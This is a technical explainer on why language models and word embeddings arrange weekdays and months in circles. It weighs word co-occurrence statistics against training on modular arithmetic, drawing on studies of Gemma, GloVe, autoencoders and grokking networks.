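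This calculation is weakest on the diagonal of the matrix, which holds each word's association with itself. Karkada and colleagues found that the exponential kernel fits the months poorly there. They point out that changing all the diagonal entries by the same amount shifts every eigenvalue equally, so the order of the harmonics stays the same. However, each harmonic's share of the variance changes. If the diagonal in the invented example were 1.5 instead of 1, the plain circle would hold 48% of the variance and the effective dimension would be 5.5. With a diagonal of 0.8, the figures would be 75% and 3.3. How flat the circle looks therefore depends partly on how often writers repeat the same day's name within a few words, which has little to do with the calendar.

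### What two models would have in common

Since the dot products equal the entries of M⋆, so do the distances, through the formula

|**w**(i) − **w**(j)|² = M⋆(i, i) + M⋆(j, j) − 2M⋆(i, j).

Two models that fit the same matrix exactly will have the same distance between every pair of days. Once their means are removed, the two sets of seven points can differ only by a rotation or reflection, so a Procrustes comparison would find a perfect match. The models should therefore share the bends in the loop as well as the cyclic order. If the counts make one gap narrower than the others, both models should have the same narrow gap.

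Models trained on different text would agree less closely. Suppose the association between two days were multiplied by 0.3 for each day separating them in one collection, and by 0.8 in another. Both models would put the days in calendar order with even gaps, but the plain circle would hold 49% of the variance in the first model and 65% in the second. The calendar order should survive almost any change of training text.

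The prediction is also weaker for ordinary word2vec, which keeps two tables of vectors, one for each word itself and one for its role as a neighbour of other words. Only the dot products between the two tables have to match M⋆, so stretching the first table and shrinking the second to compensate would fit just as well. Karkada and colleagues show that the word vectors are then fixed only up to an invertible linear map, which can turn the circle into an ellipse but keeps the days in order around it. They recover the stricter result by assuming that the two tables start training as rotated copies of each other.

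None of this proves anything about a transformer, whose vectors depend on all the preceding text. Karkada and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models learned correlations between pairs of tokens before more complicated patterns, and they suggest that the later learning builds on the earlier. This is plausible, but Storan and colleagues rightly call the step from word embeddings to a language model's activations an empirical premise.

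### When the assumptions fail

The proof assumes that the members of the cycle are equally spaced, that the counts have translation symmetry, that M⋆ is positive semi-definite (has no negative eigenvalues), and that the embedding has enough dimensions. Weekdays probably violate the first two assumptions, because Saturday and Sunday form a weekend and writers often mention them together.

If the entry for Saturday and Sunday in the invented matrix is 0.9 instead of 0.6 and everything else stays the same, the matrix is no longer circulant, and its eigenvectors have to be calculated numerically. The two largest eigenvalues after removing the mean are now unequal, at 1.18 and 1.01, and the loop becomes slightly longer along the line from Wednesday to the weekend. The days stay in calendar order, but in the plane of the first two components the gap between Saturday and Sunday shrinks from 51 degrees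 to 32. The gaps on either side of the weekend widen to 69 degrees, and the four gaps between workdays are 44 or 51 degrees. Gupta and colleagues measured more even gaps in Llama 3.1 8B, from 44 to 60 degrees, so if word counts shaped that circle, the weekend effect was weaker than in this example.

A contrast between workdays and weekend wouldn't scramble the order either. Suppose the matrix had an extra component in which all five workdays share one value and both weekend days share another. If it were strong enough, it would become the first principal component, and the workdays would line up on one side of the plot with the weekend on the other. But the contrast gives Monday and Friday the same value, so it can't weaken the direction that separates the start of the working week from its end. That direction would still be the second component, and the days would form a D-shaped loop in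 the right order. The order would be lost only if the counts made the workdays nearly interchangeable, with Monday as close to Thursday as to Tuesday.

Unequal spacing has a similar effect. If people wrote about Saturday and Sunday as though they were half a day apart, the pair's matrix entry would rise and the gap between them on the circle would narrow. Karkada and colleagues have no formula for unevenly spaced items, but they calculated the eigenvectors numerically for the 48 contiguous US states, using a matrix that depended only on the distances between states. The leading eigenvectors still varied slowly across the map. Historical years are evenly spaced, but the researchers found kinks in the curve at the two world wars, which a great many Wikipedia articles discuss.

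The weekend can also produce a negative eigenvalue. Saturday might appear near Sunday at four times the chance rate, while each appears near another mention of itself at only three times the chance rate. The entry for Saturday with Sunday would then be 1.2, and the entry for each day with itself would be 1. The distance formula would give a squared distance of 1 + 1 − 2.4 = −0.4, but a squared distance can't be negative. A model with a single table of vectors has to leave out the direction with the negative eigenvalue. In the seven-day example, it would place Saturday and Sunday about 0.26 apart, compared with 0.89 when the counts are symmetric.

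Negative eigenvalues are common in practice, and Karkada and colleagues found about as many of them as positive ones in the Wikipedia matrix. With two tables of vectors, a negative eigenvalue contributes to the word vectors as if it were positive, so it can add bends to the loop instead of removing them. The circle still appears if the positive and negative parts of the matrix each have translation symmetry, but the kernel that sets its size is then harder to measure. The exponential formula predicted the relative sizes of the harmonics in their data but usually got the overall scale wrong.

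Too few dimensions would make the circle flatter. If the seven days were the entire vocabulary, three dimensions would hold only the plain circle and the shift common to all the days, so the effective dimension would fall from 4.5 to 2. In a real vocabulary, the weekdays compete for dimensions with every other subject. In their 2025 study of Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the three strongest directions concerned biography, government and geography.

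A direction's eigenvalue grows with the number of words that share its pattern. If words for offices, sport and nightlife also reflected the contrast between workdays and the weekend, a small embedding might keep that contrast while losing the order of Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. A circle can also survive in this way if many words follow the cycle. This is how Karkada and colleagues explain why the month circle survived when they removed all the counts between months.

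## Does the word-count explanation hold in tests?

In theory, symmetric word counts are enough to produce a circle. They explain the circles in real models only if the counts in actual text are symmetric enough and the models' representations reflect those counts. The results for months support this explanation, although researchers have compared very few language models with the counts. The evidence for weekdays is weaker, and one well-known set of word embeddings trained only on word counts has no clear weekday circle.

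### Wikipedia and Gemma 2 2B

Karkada and colleagues took their counts from a November 2023 copy of English Wikipedia. They dropped articles of fewer than 200 words and kept only the 25,000 most common words, which left 2.72 billion tokens from 3.37 million articles. For each interval, they averaged the association over all pairs of months that far apart, then fitted the exponential curve to the averages.

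They used the fitted curve to predict where the months should lie, then compared the prediction with two sets of vectors. One set was word embeddings from the same Wikipedia counts. The other came from Google's Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, given prompts such as "The month of the year is January". In both sets, the months formed a loop in calendar order, and the plots looked much like the predicted one. In three dimensions, the loop had the predicted saddle shape, which the team compares to a Pringle. They also repeated the Wikipedia test, counting each date, such as "January 1", as a single word. The 365 vectors traced the predicted waves, which is a harder test because many more points have to match.

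Storan and colleagues measured the symmetry in the much smaller text8 collection. The average association for all pairs of months the same distance apart accounted for 87% of the variation between pairs. Perfect symmetry would also give each harmonic equal variance in its two directions, but the variances were 2.17 and 1.59 for the first harmonic and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second. The first harmonic is therefore 2.3 times as strong as the second, and the month loop is about 17% longer in one direction than in the other, a noticeable departure from a perfect circle but far too small to change the order of the months.

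Karkada and colleagues calculated the Wikipedia embeddings directly from the eigenvectors of the count matrix, the same eigenvectors that the theory describes, instead of training them step by step as word2vec does. The embeddings' agreement with the theory shows that the month counts are nearly symmetric, but it is weak evidence of what a neural network learns.

The independent test uses Gemma, and its evidence is a visual comparison, with no score for the months. Gemma is also the only language model in the study. The study uses a second model, EmbeddingGemma, for the US states, but that model belongs to the same family. One small model is weak evidence for a claim about language models in general. Mistral and Llama models also represent the months in a circle, but nobody appears to have checked whether their harmonics match the word counts.

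The prediction usually gets the overall size of the loop wrong because the real matrix, M⋆, has negative eigenvalues. The vectors' dot products match a different matrix, |M⋆|, in which those eigenvalues are made positive. The team estimated the curve from M⋆ because that requires only the months' own counts, while |M⋆| depends on all 25,000 words.

This looks like a fault in the estimate rather than the explanation. The month entries in the team's calculated |M⋆| also depended mainly on the distance between months, so a circle should still appear. The overall size matters little in a comparison with Gemma, because the scale of Gemma's vectors is arbitrary.

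### Deleting the counts between months

To test whether month counts cause the month circle, Karkada and colleagues removed them. They set the co-occurrence probability of every pair of months to the chance value, P(i)P(j), which turned all 144 month entries in M⋆ to zero. In these entries, January is no more closely associated with February than with July. They then calculated 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the whole altered matrix. The months (leaving out May) still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the deleted counts.

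The missing information came from other words. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" appears more often with "August". A model that has to reproduce those associations will give "December" and "January" similar vectors, even if the two months never appear together.

In an ideal case, two such helper words would be enough. Number the months from January = 0, and suppose that month *m* has an association of cos(30*m*°) with a word that peaks in January and sin(30*m*°) with a word that peaks in April. If the two helper words have vectors of length 1 at right angles, the month's vector needs the coordinates

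(cos(30*m*°), sin(30*m*°))

to give the right dot products. These are the coordinates of twelve evenly spaced points on a circle.

The team tested this with a matrix of 22 words, the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with all the month-month entries set to zero. The months formed a circle in the right order, this time with May included. When the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the months had no clear order. Using a hundred seasonal words gave a very accurate reconstruction. The error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of seasonal words, so four times as many would roughly halve it.

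The ten-word result is less striking given how the helper words were chosen. To find seasonal words, the team measured how similar each word was to the twelve month vectors and scored how strongly that similarity rose and fell once per year. The score uses the calendar order, so high-scoring words are bound to be good at restoring that order. Random words, which are a fairer test, also reduced the error as their number grew, but more slowly.

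The experiment also changed less of the data than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract gives the example of removing every sentence in which two months occur together, but the team edited only the counts for pairs of months. Deleting a sentence about a ski season that runs from December to March would also lower the counts for "ski" with those months. The circle might well survive that too, since many sentences mention a season and only one month. The team cites earlier research in which analogies between words such as "king" and "queen" still worked after the researchers had deleted every sentence containing both words.

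### A hidden time of year

To explain why the circle survives, Karkada and colleagues use their model of a hidden time of year, in which every seasonal word has its own peak. The months are only twelve of many such words, and the main eigenvectors are sines and cosines over the whole set.

If φ(*i*) is word *i*'s entry in one of these eigenvectors and λ is the eigenvalue, then

φ(*i*) = (1/λ) × Σ M(*i*, *j*) φ(*j*),

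where the sum covers every seasonal word *j*. A month's coordinate is therefore a weighted sum over all the seasonal words. With 1,200 evenly spread words, the twelve months contribute about 1% of the sum, and deleting the month-month entries removes only that 1%. Every month loses the same share, so the circle shrinks slightly and keeps its order.

The general argument compares the size of the deletion with the gaps between eigenvalues. The leading eigenvalues and the gaps grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion always affects 144 entries. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far the eigenvectors can turn to roughly the ratio of the deletion's size to the gaps, which approaches zero as the number of words grows. The argument applies only if the embedding has few dimensions compared with the vocabulary, because a model with enough dimensions to fit every entry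 would also fit the zeros. It also doesn't guarantee the result with ten helpers, because the months would normally supply more than half of a sum over 22 words.

Seasonal words also differ in ways unrelated to the season. The team therefore analysed a second model in which each word has a time of year and several yes-or-no attributes, such as male or female. If the season and the attributes affect the counts independently, they occupy directions at right angles to each other and the circle is unchanged. Some mixing is likely with real words, because "snow", for example, is linked to particular places as well as to winter.

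### Do weekdays have helper words?

Karkada and colleagues didn't test the weekdays, and nobody seems to have repeated the removal experiment with them. The weekday circle might not survive it, because many words related to nature distinguish April from October but very few distinguish Tuesday from Wednesday.

Research on people suggests what the helpers might be. In *Mental Representations of Weekdays*, Ellis, Wiseman and Jenkins (2015) asked 60 students to write down any words they associated with each day. Excluding personal events such as appointments, the students listed fewer words for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday than for the other days. These three names are also less common in web pages, books and the British National Corpus. The middle of the week therefore probably has the fewest helpers, and the contrast between workdays and weekend doesn't help to order those days either.

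The emotional tone of the students' words was more useful. Thirty other people rated the words. Ratings of pleasantness rose from Monday to Friday, then dipped slightly at the weekend. Ratings of excitement also rose through the week, then dropped sharply on Sunday. Ratings of feeling in control fell from Monday to Friday and partly recovered at the weekend. When the three ratings were combined, each workday was closest to the workdays next to it, and Monday and Friday were the farthest apart.

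This pattern could support a circle. Monday and Friday are three steps apart on the weekday circle, the maximum distance, and the reversals at the weekend would bring Sunday back towards Monday. Words about mood and energy might therefore help form a circle of weekdays, as "ski" and "beach" do for months. But the evidence comes from word associations given by a small group of British students, and no one has shown the same gradient in word counts from ordinary text.

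A forum post, *Semantic phonons lattice vibrations in AI internals*, reports less encouraging results from an independent test with word embeddings. In a 300-dimensional version of GloVe, the weekdays did not really form a circle, and the months formed a loose arc and were largely out of order. Gemma 2B, an older relative of the model that Karkada and colleagues used, had recognisable circles for both, and the one for weekdays was close to perfect. Eight compass directions also formed a good circle in Gemma 2B and a reasonable one in GloVe.

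The author picked the best-fitting layer and pair of principal components for each concept and let the fitting program ignore outliers, so the Gemma plots show the model at its best. GloVe has no layers, but even with the other allowances it did not arrange the weekdays in a circle. The post attributes this to GloVe having too few dimensions, with over 1,300 words per dimension compared with 25 in the removal experiment. That may be right, but checking it would require a GloVe embedding with more dimensions. For now, the result counts against the simplest form of the text-statistics explanation, because a method that learns only from word counts should find the weekday circle if counts alone produce it.

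### May

"May" provides a natural experiment because most of its occurrences don't refer to the month. Storan and colleagues found it 19,115 times in text8, about six times as often as any other month. Its uses as a verb weaken the month's associations, because M⋆ divides out each word's overall frequency.

The team kept an occurrence of "May" only if it came just after a number, just before two numbers, or next to another month. This left 3,129 occurrences (16%), similar to the totals for the other months. The average cosine similarity between the months' vectors and their predicted positions rose from 0.90 to 0.96. In word embeddings, the position of "May" therefore depends on how writers use the word, including uses unrelated to the calendar, as the text-statistics explanation predicts.

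Gemma 2 2B starts with the same problem. When Karkada and colleagues gave it the month names alone, "May" was out of place on the circle in every layer. The distortion faded only when the prompt made the meaning clear. The starting vector apparently reflects both meanings, and the later layers use the context to recover the right one. This fits the idea that a language model builds on word counts, but the theory can't describe the correction because it gives every word a single fixed vector. The team lists this as a limitation.

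Ambiguity may account for much of the gap between word embeddings and language models on other subjects too. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested how well each could predict the coordinates of places and the years in which historical figures died. Fixed word vectors could predict much of what the language models could. Vectors for specific Wikipedia entries, where each name refers to only one person or place, matched Pythia-2.8B on places and Llama-2-7B on years of death. If the months are similar, context mainly helps by establishing which "May" the writer means, and word counts explain most of the rest.

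### How correlated words form a circle in small autoencoders

Word embeddings are trained to reproduce co-occurrence counts, so it is not very surprising that they inherit the shape of those counts. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested networks trained on a different task. They divided the WikiText-103 collection into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each, which gave 1.6 million training examples, each a list of ones and zeros. They then trained an autoencoder to compress each list into a smaller number of dimensions, *m*, and recover the original.

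If **w**ᵢ is the vector for word *i*, and *x*ⱼ is 1 when word *j* is present and 0 otherwise, the output for word *i* is

ReLU(Σ (**w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ) *x*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ),

where *b*ᵢ is an adjustable constant and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. With fewer dimensions than words, the vectors can't all be at right angles, so the presence of one word affects the output for others. Earlier research mostly treated this interference as noise. Prieto and colleagues showed that it can help when the words tend to appear together.

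Suppose a linear network, without the ReLU or the constant, has only two dimensions for the twelve months. If the months are evenly correlated, the network does best by placing them on a circle where the dot product of two months is one sixth of the cosine of the angle between them. If a text mentions only January, the output for January is 1/6, or 0.17. If it also mentions December and February, they raise January's output to 0.46, while the output for July is −0.46. A ReLU would set July's output to zero. If the text mentions all twelve months, their contributions cancel out.

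In the WikiText data, January appeared more often with December and February than with August, and applying PCA to the month columns gave a circle before any training. The month vectors learned by an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions also formed a circle. The vectors for "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months those words occur with, so the presence of "December" helped the network recover "Christmas".

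The circle depends on compression. In artificial data with twelve cyclically correlated features, the autoencoder learned a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged the features in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the interference. With twelve, it gave each feature its own direction, and the circle disappeared. In real text, the months also became nearly perpendicular to one another as *m* increased. This happened while the first ten Roman numerals were still in order, probably because the months are common enough to be worth separate directions.

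Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours shared directions. Perpendicular vectors of length 1 for 10,000 words have a total squared length of 10,000, while the best linear compression into 1,000 dimensions has a total of 1,000. With weight decay, groups of related words stayed together at sizes where they started to separate without it.

Extra dimensions therefore preserve the circle in one theory, by helping a word embedding match the counts, and remove it in the other, by letting an autoencoder keep the words apart. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions for about 256,000 tokens, or 111 tokens per dimension, so it has to compress more than an autoencoder with ten words per dimension. The comparison is rough because a language model has to predict new words, not just recover the ones it was given.

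Prieto and colleagues also found a weekday circle in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, both in the raw data and in the learned vectors. This partly offsets the failure in GloVe. Each of the autoencoder's examples covered ten lines or paragraphs, while GloVe uses a window of nearby words, so the weekday pattern may be clearer over longer stretches of text. A small transformer trained on WikiText also learned a month circle, but its task was to list the words that had already appeared, which is closer to the autoencoder's task than to ordinary language modelling.

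### Chords, stars and other symmetries

If symmetry in the counts determines the shape, other symmetries should produce other shapes. Storan and colleagues worked out the shapes for any group of operations that leaves the counts unchanged. For the months, the only such operation is a shift along the calendar, which produces the familiar circles.

Two operations map the 24 major and minor chords onto one another. Transposition moves every chord up by the same amount, and inversion exchanges major chords with minor ones. If Bach's chord counts are symmetric under both, the interleaved circles of major and minor chords should be the same size. The team tested the symmetry by averaging all the table entries that it makes equal. The resulting 19 averages accounted for 82% of the variation in the table's 300 distinct entries, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to that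 figure. The chord vectors matched their predicted positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 in the main plane and 0.80 in the third.

This is useful support because the theory could easily have failed. If the chord counts had been symmetric under transposition but not inversion, the two circles would have had no reason to be the same size. But as with the months, the team calculated the vectors directly from the counts, not from a trained network. They also tested a trained network, ChordBERT, and found a similarity of 0.91, but in that test they estimated the circles' sizes from the network's own activations.

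The same limitation affects their largest test on language models. Earlier research had found that seven models arrange stars and constellations on a sphere. In five of them, the team found the additional harmonics that their theory predicts for a sphere, in the right order. They again used the models' activations in place of word counts, so the result shows that the models' arrangement is symmetric but doesn't show that the symmetry came from text. When they counted words in text8, they found no usable pattern. Word counts from four astronomy books produced a rough sphere, with a similarity of 0.55 compared with 0.22 for shuffled labels, but the team had selected those books from 24 because their counts correlated with real positions in the sky.

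### Could the circle have another cause?

These experiments show that text contains enough information to produce a month circle and that simple learning methods extract it, but they don't show that large language models form their circles this way. Gupta and colleagues write only that such shapes "can arise" from regularities in the data. We would expect the match with Gemma if counts are the cause, but a model that learned the calendar in some other way would also place January near February.

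Correlations aren't necessary for a circle either. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers that wrap around after 112, showing it each pair only once so that no two numbers were correlated. The network still formed circles, because sines and cosines are useful for the calculation. The researchers suggest distinguishing these circles from ones caused by correlations by checking whether the arrangement matches how often the items occur together. That works for their small networks, but months occur together in calendar order in text, and language models also use them for calendar arithmetic, so the arrangement would match under either explanation.

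The removal experiment makes the text-statistics explanation more plausible but also harder to refute. If hundreds of words carry information about the time of year, two models can learn the same circle from quite different texts, which would help explain why the circle is so common. But deleting a few sentences wouldn't be enough to test the explanation. A test would require disrupting the months' links with the whole seasonal vocabulary and training a new language model on the result. Researchers have altered training text in a similar way for ordinary numbers, but apparently not for months or weekdays.

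An easier test would compare how the loops are distorted. The month loop in text8 is 17% longer in one direction, which calendar arithmetic doesn't explain, since it treats all months alike. If the loops in Gemma, Llama and Mistral were stretched along the same months as the loop from a large sample of text, word counts would be the most likely cause.

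## Can training on arithmetic produce the same kind of circle?

Small networks trained only on wrap-around addition also arrange their numbers in circles. Researchers reported this in 2022, two years before Engels and colleagues described the weekday circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The earlier finding inspired the calendar questions they used to test their models. These networks are the main reason to take the task-use explanation seriously. But training on arithmetic doesn't always produce a circle, and when it does, the numbers are often out of counting order.

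### Adding on a clock face

Addition modulo 12 keeps only the remainder after division by 12. People add hours this way, so a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on addition modulo 53, giving each of the 53 numbers its own adjustable vector. The network soon got the training sums right but failed on sums it hadn't seen, and PCA showed no pattern in its vectors. Eventually it could solve all the unseen sums too, and by then the vectors lay in a circle. The network never saw any text, so the circle must have come from the task.

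Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network uses its circles. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the possible sums modulo 113 and found that it turns addition into rotation, which later papers call the "clock" method. On a circle of 12 numbers, for example, each step is 30 degrees, so adding 10 and 3 means adding 300 and 90 degrees. The total, 390 degrees, is a full turn plus 30 degrees, which is the position of 1.

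The network has coordinates instead of angles, so it combines them using two trigonometric identities:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

The coordinates of 10 are (0.50, −0.87) and those of 3 are (0, 1). The first identity gives 0.50 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.50 × 1 = 0.50. The point (0.87, 0.50) is at 30 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and this point. The right answer, 1, scores 1.00, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7 scores −1.00.

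With 113 numbers in counting order on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a little noise would cause mistakes. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart respectively. If all five circles count equally, the right answer's scores add up to 5 and its neighbours' to −2.0. Removing the frequencies that correspond to these five circles reduced the network to guessing, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance.

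### The pizza method

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks modulo 59 and found that some of them start with the same kind of circle but average the two vectors instead of adding the two angles. The average is a point inside the circle. In the example with 12 numbers, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15 degrees, half the angle of the answer. The numbers 8 and 5 also add up to 1, and their midpoint is at 195 degrees, directly across the centre. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. The area around each line looks like two opposite slices of pizza.

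This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The sum of 1 and 7 is 8 and the sum of 2 and 8 is 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint doesn't determine the sum. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of a pizza network's circles, it got 33% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91% right, while a clock network with three circles got them all right.

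The clock method has to multiply coordinates, which attention can do. The pizza method only needs absolute values, which an MLP can calculate easily. As Zhong and colleagues weakened the attention in their networks, the usual method changed from clock to pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods carry out the same abstract procedure, and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) notes that both begin with numbers on a circle. Finding a circle in a model's embeddings therefore doesn't show how the model calculates with it.

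### Sums don't favour calendar order

In the pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely, consecutive numbers were 17, 3 and 44 places apart on the three main circles. Addition works just as well in these orders because, if each number *x* is at position *qx*, the positions of *a* and *b* add up to *qa* + *qb*, which is the position of *a* + *b*. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) states that *q* must have no common factor with the modulus.

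For the seven weekdays, every *q* from 1 to 6 meets this condition, so any of the three harmonics would work. In the second harmonic, each day is a step of 103 degrees, so three days after Monday is at 309 degrees, which is Thursday's position. A network could put Monday between Thursday and Friday and still answer every question correctly. For the months, ignoring direction, *q* can be 1 or 5, and *q* = 5 puts January between June and August.

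If a model used the circle only for sums, calendar order would therefore have no advantage. If each model's strongest weekday harmonic were chosen at random from the three, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL would all have calendar order only 1 time in 27. Text statistics do favour calendar order, which supports the text-statistics explanation. However, language models also have to perform other tasks with dates, such as judging which of two days is sooner, and some of these might favour calendar order too.

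Training on arithmetic doesn't always produce a circle. Of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy, only 34% had circular embeddings. The share was 10% with two layers, 12% with three and 6% with four. In some of the others, the embeddings lay along a line or a curve in three dimensions. The test for circularity probably excluded some rough circles, because it required the first four principal components to match sine waves almost exactly. Even so, networks can solve the same task with different shapes.

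Training on several tasks may narrow the range of representations a model learns. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained models on seven geometric tasks using the coordinates of 5,075 cities. Models trained on different tasks arranged the cities differently, but training on several tasks made the arrangements more alike, even between models that had no tasks in common. Language models also learn many tasks that involve dates, so the task-use explanation is more plausible if it covers all of these tasks, not just arithmetic. But nobody has shown that a mixture of calendar tasks produces the weekday circle.

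### Peaks and readable remainders

Modular-addition networks learn only from sums, while language models learn from text that may include sums. Fu and colleagues separated the effects of text and sums on how models represent ordinary numbers by training some models on altered text and others only on addition. They studied the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999, each of which Llama 3's tokenizer represents as a single token.

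They distinguish two kinds of similarity between models:

- Spectral convergence means that the models' embeddings have peaks at the same periods. If the 1,000 vectors are put in counting order and broken down into waves, a peak at period 10 means that part of the pattern repeats every ten numbers. Nearly every model they examined had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10.
- Geometric convergence means that a linear probe can also read a number's remainder from its vector. For period 2 the remainder shows whether the number is odd or even, and for period 10 it is the last digit.

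Remainders can't be read linearly without a peak, but a peak doesn't guarantee that they can. Fu and colleagues proved this with an artificial embedding that gives each number *n* a position on a line:

*e*(*n*) = *Ar* + *Bm*

Here *r* is the remainder after dividing *n* by the period, and *m* is the number of complete periods below *n*. For period 10, *n* = 47 gives *r* = 7 and *m* = 4. *A* sets the distance between different last digits, and *B* sets the distance between consecutive blocks of ten numbers.

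Suppose *A* is 5 and *B* is 0.03. Every number ending in 7 falls between 35 and 38, and every number ending in 8 falls between 40 and 43, so nine cuts along the line separate the ten last digits. If *B* is 50 instead, 47 moves to 235, 48 to 240 and 57 to 285. The numbers are now in counting order, so the last digits run from 0 to 9 a hundred times. A linear classifier can divide the line into at most ten stretches and assign one digit to each, so its accuracy is at most 10.9%.

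The pattern at period 10 is equally strong in both cases, because its strength depends only on how far apart the averages for the ten last digits are, and increasing *B* moves all ten by the same amount. The standard deviation of these averages is 14.4 whether *B* is 0.03 or 50. But among numbers with the same last digit, the standard deviation grows from 0.9 to 1,443, so the groups overlap completely.

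### Different networks, same text

Fu and colleagues found the same problem in real networks. They trained several designs, most with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. They scored each probe from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect accuracy. At period 10, a score of 85 means the probe got 87% of the last digits right.

The transformer scored 96 at period 2 and 85 at period 10. Gated DeltaNet, a newer design that passes a running memory from token to token, scored 95 and 78. The LSTM, a much older design of this kind, scored at chance for every period, although its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. The LSTM's vectors varied so much among numbers with the same last digit that the ten groups overlapped, as in the artificial example with a large *B*.

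Adding residual connections, which create the residual stream in transformers, raised the LSTM's scores to 85 at period 2 and 39 at period 10. The training algorithm also affected the scores. At period 10, the transformer scored 85 with the recent Muon algorithm and 72 with the more common AdamW, while Mamba-2, another design, scored slightly higher with AdamW. Models trained on identical text can therefore differ in how clearly they represent the same pattern.

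### Altering the text

Fu and colleagues tested which features of the text matter by retraining the transformer with different kinds of information removed. The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained after every alteration, but some alterations lowered the probe scores.

| Alteration | Effect on the model's information | Score at period 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Full text, up to 1,024 tokens at a time | 85 |
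| At most 8 numbers per segment | Hides most other numbers | 77 |
| Pieces of 64 tokens | Hides distant context | 72 |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | Hides nearly all other numbers | 53 |
| Pieces of 8 tokens | Leaves only short phrases | 52 |
| Pieces of 4 tokens | Leaves only very short phrases | 47 |
| 1 number per segment | Hides all other numbers | 45 |
| Pieces of 2 tokens | Leaves only adjacent pairs of tokens | 41 |
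| Number sequences from other documents | Breaks the link between numbers and the words around them | 29 |
| Random numbers, equally common overall | Leaves only how common each number is | Chance |

The random replacements show that the peaks can come solely from how often each number appears. These counts follow a pattern that repeats every ten, probably because people like round numbers. An embedding that reflects only how common each number is will therefore have the peaks, but a probe can't recover the last digit from it.

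The words around a number seem especially informative. A model trained with no two numbers visible together still scored 45, while one trained on realistic sequences of numbers among unrelated words scored only 29. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because inserting numbers from other documents creates misleading associations, while hiding numbers only removes information. But the result resembles what Karkada and colleagues found for the months. After they deleted the counts of how often months appear together, words such as "ski" could still restore the circle.

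Structure learned from text also helps with arithmetic later. When Fu and colleagues trained the models further on addition, the one first trained on normal text learned faster than the one first trained on random numbers. A language model could therefore learn the weekday circle from text and only later use it to calculate. In that case, the circle's usefulness for calculation wouldn't explain why it formed.

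### Training on addition alone

Fu and colleagues also trained 300-million-parameter transformers from scratch on addition, with no ordinary text. Some models added numbers of up to nine digits, and others numbers of up to three. They trained each kind with both Muon and AdamW, using two random starting points for each.

All the models trained on nine-digit addition developed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 and had nearly perfect linear probe scores. A circular probe got the last digit right 84% of the time, compared with 11% for the three-digit models, which is about the same as guessing. The three-digit models' peaks varied with the training algorithm and the starting point, and their linear probe scores stayed near chance. The three-digit model trained with AdamW could solve new sums from one starting point but not from the other.

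The difference comes from the tokenizer, which splits long numbers into groups of three digits, so 123,456,789 becomes the tokens 123, 456 and 789. If the last tokens of two numbers are 789 and 345, their sum is 1,134, so the model has to output 134 and carry 1. Each output token is therefore a sum modulo 1,000, and patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10 fit exactly into 1,000. In the three-digit problems, every number was a single token and no sum exceeded 999, so none wrapped around.

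In a direct test on six-digit addition, models developed the peaks and readable remainders when the tokenizer split numbers into three-digit groups, but developed neither when it kept most six-digit numbers whole. Addition produces this structure when the model has to handle wrap-around, and tokenization can determine whether it has to.

The number system determines the periods. A model trained on addition in base 15 had perfect scores at periods 3, 5 and 15, while one trained in base 16 stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the base splits into factors with no common divisor. The remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine the remainder after division by 15, so the model can solve two smaller problems. Sixteen can't be split this way. Neither can 113, but Nanda and colleagues still found five circles in their network, so such a base doesn't rule out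 circles. It may only leave the choice of periods open.

### What carries over to weekdays and months

Training on calendar arithmetic could plausibly produce a circle. Calendar sums wrap around at seven days or twelve months, so they meet the condition that three-digit addition did not.

If the factor explanation also applies to calendars, training on arithmetic might not produce the usual month circle. Twelve is 3 times 4, so a model could use one pattern that repeats every three months and another that repeats every four. The first would group January with April, July and October, and the second would group it with May and September. Together the two patterns identify every month, but neither arranges all twelve in calendar order around a circle. Seven is prime, so the factor explanation wouldn't determine which of the three weekday harmonics a model uses.

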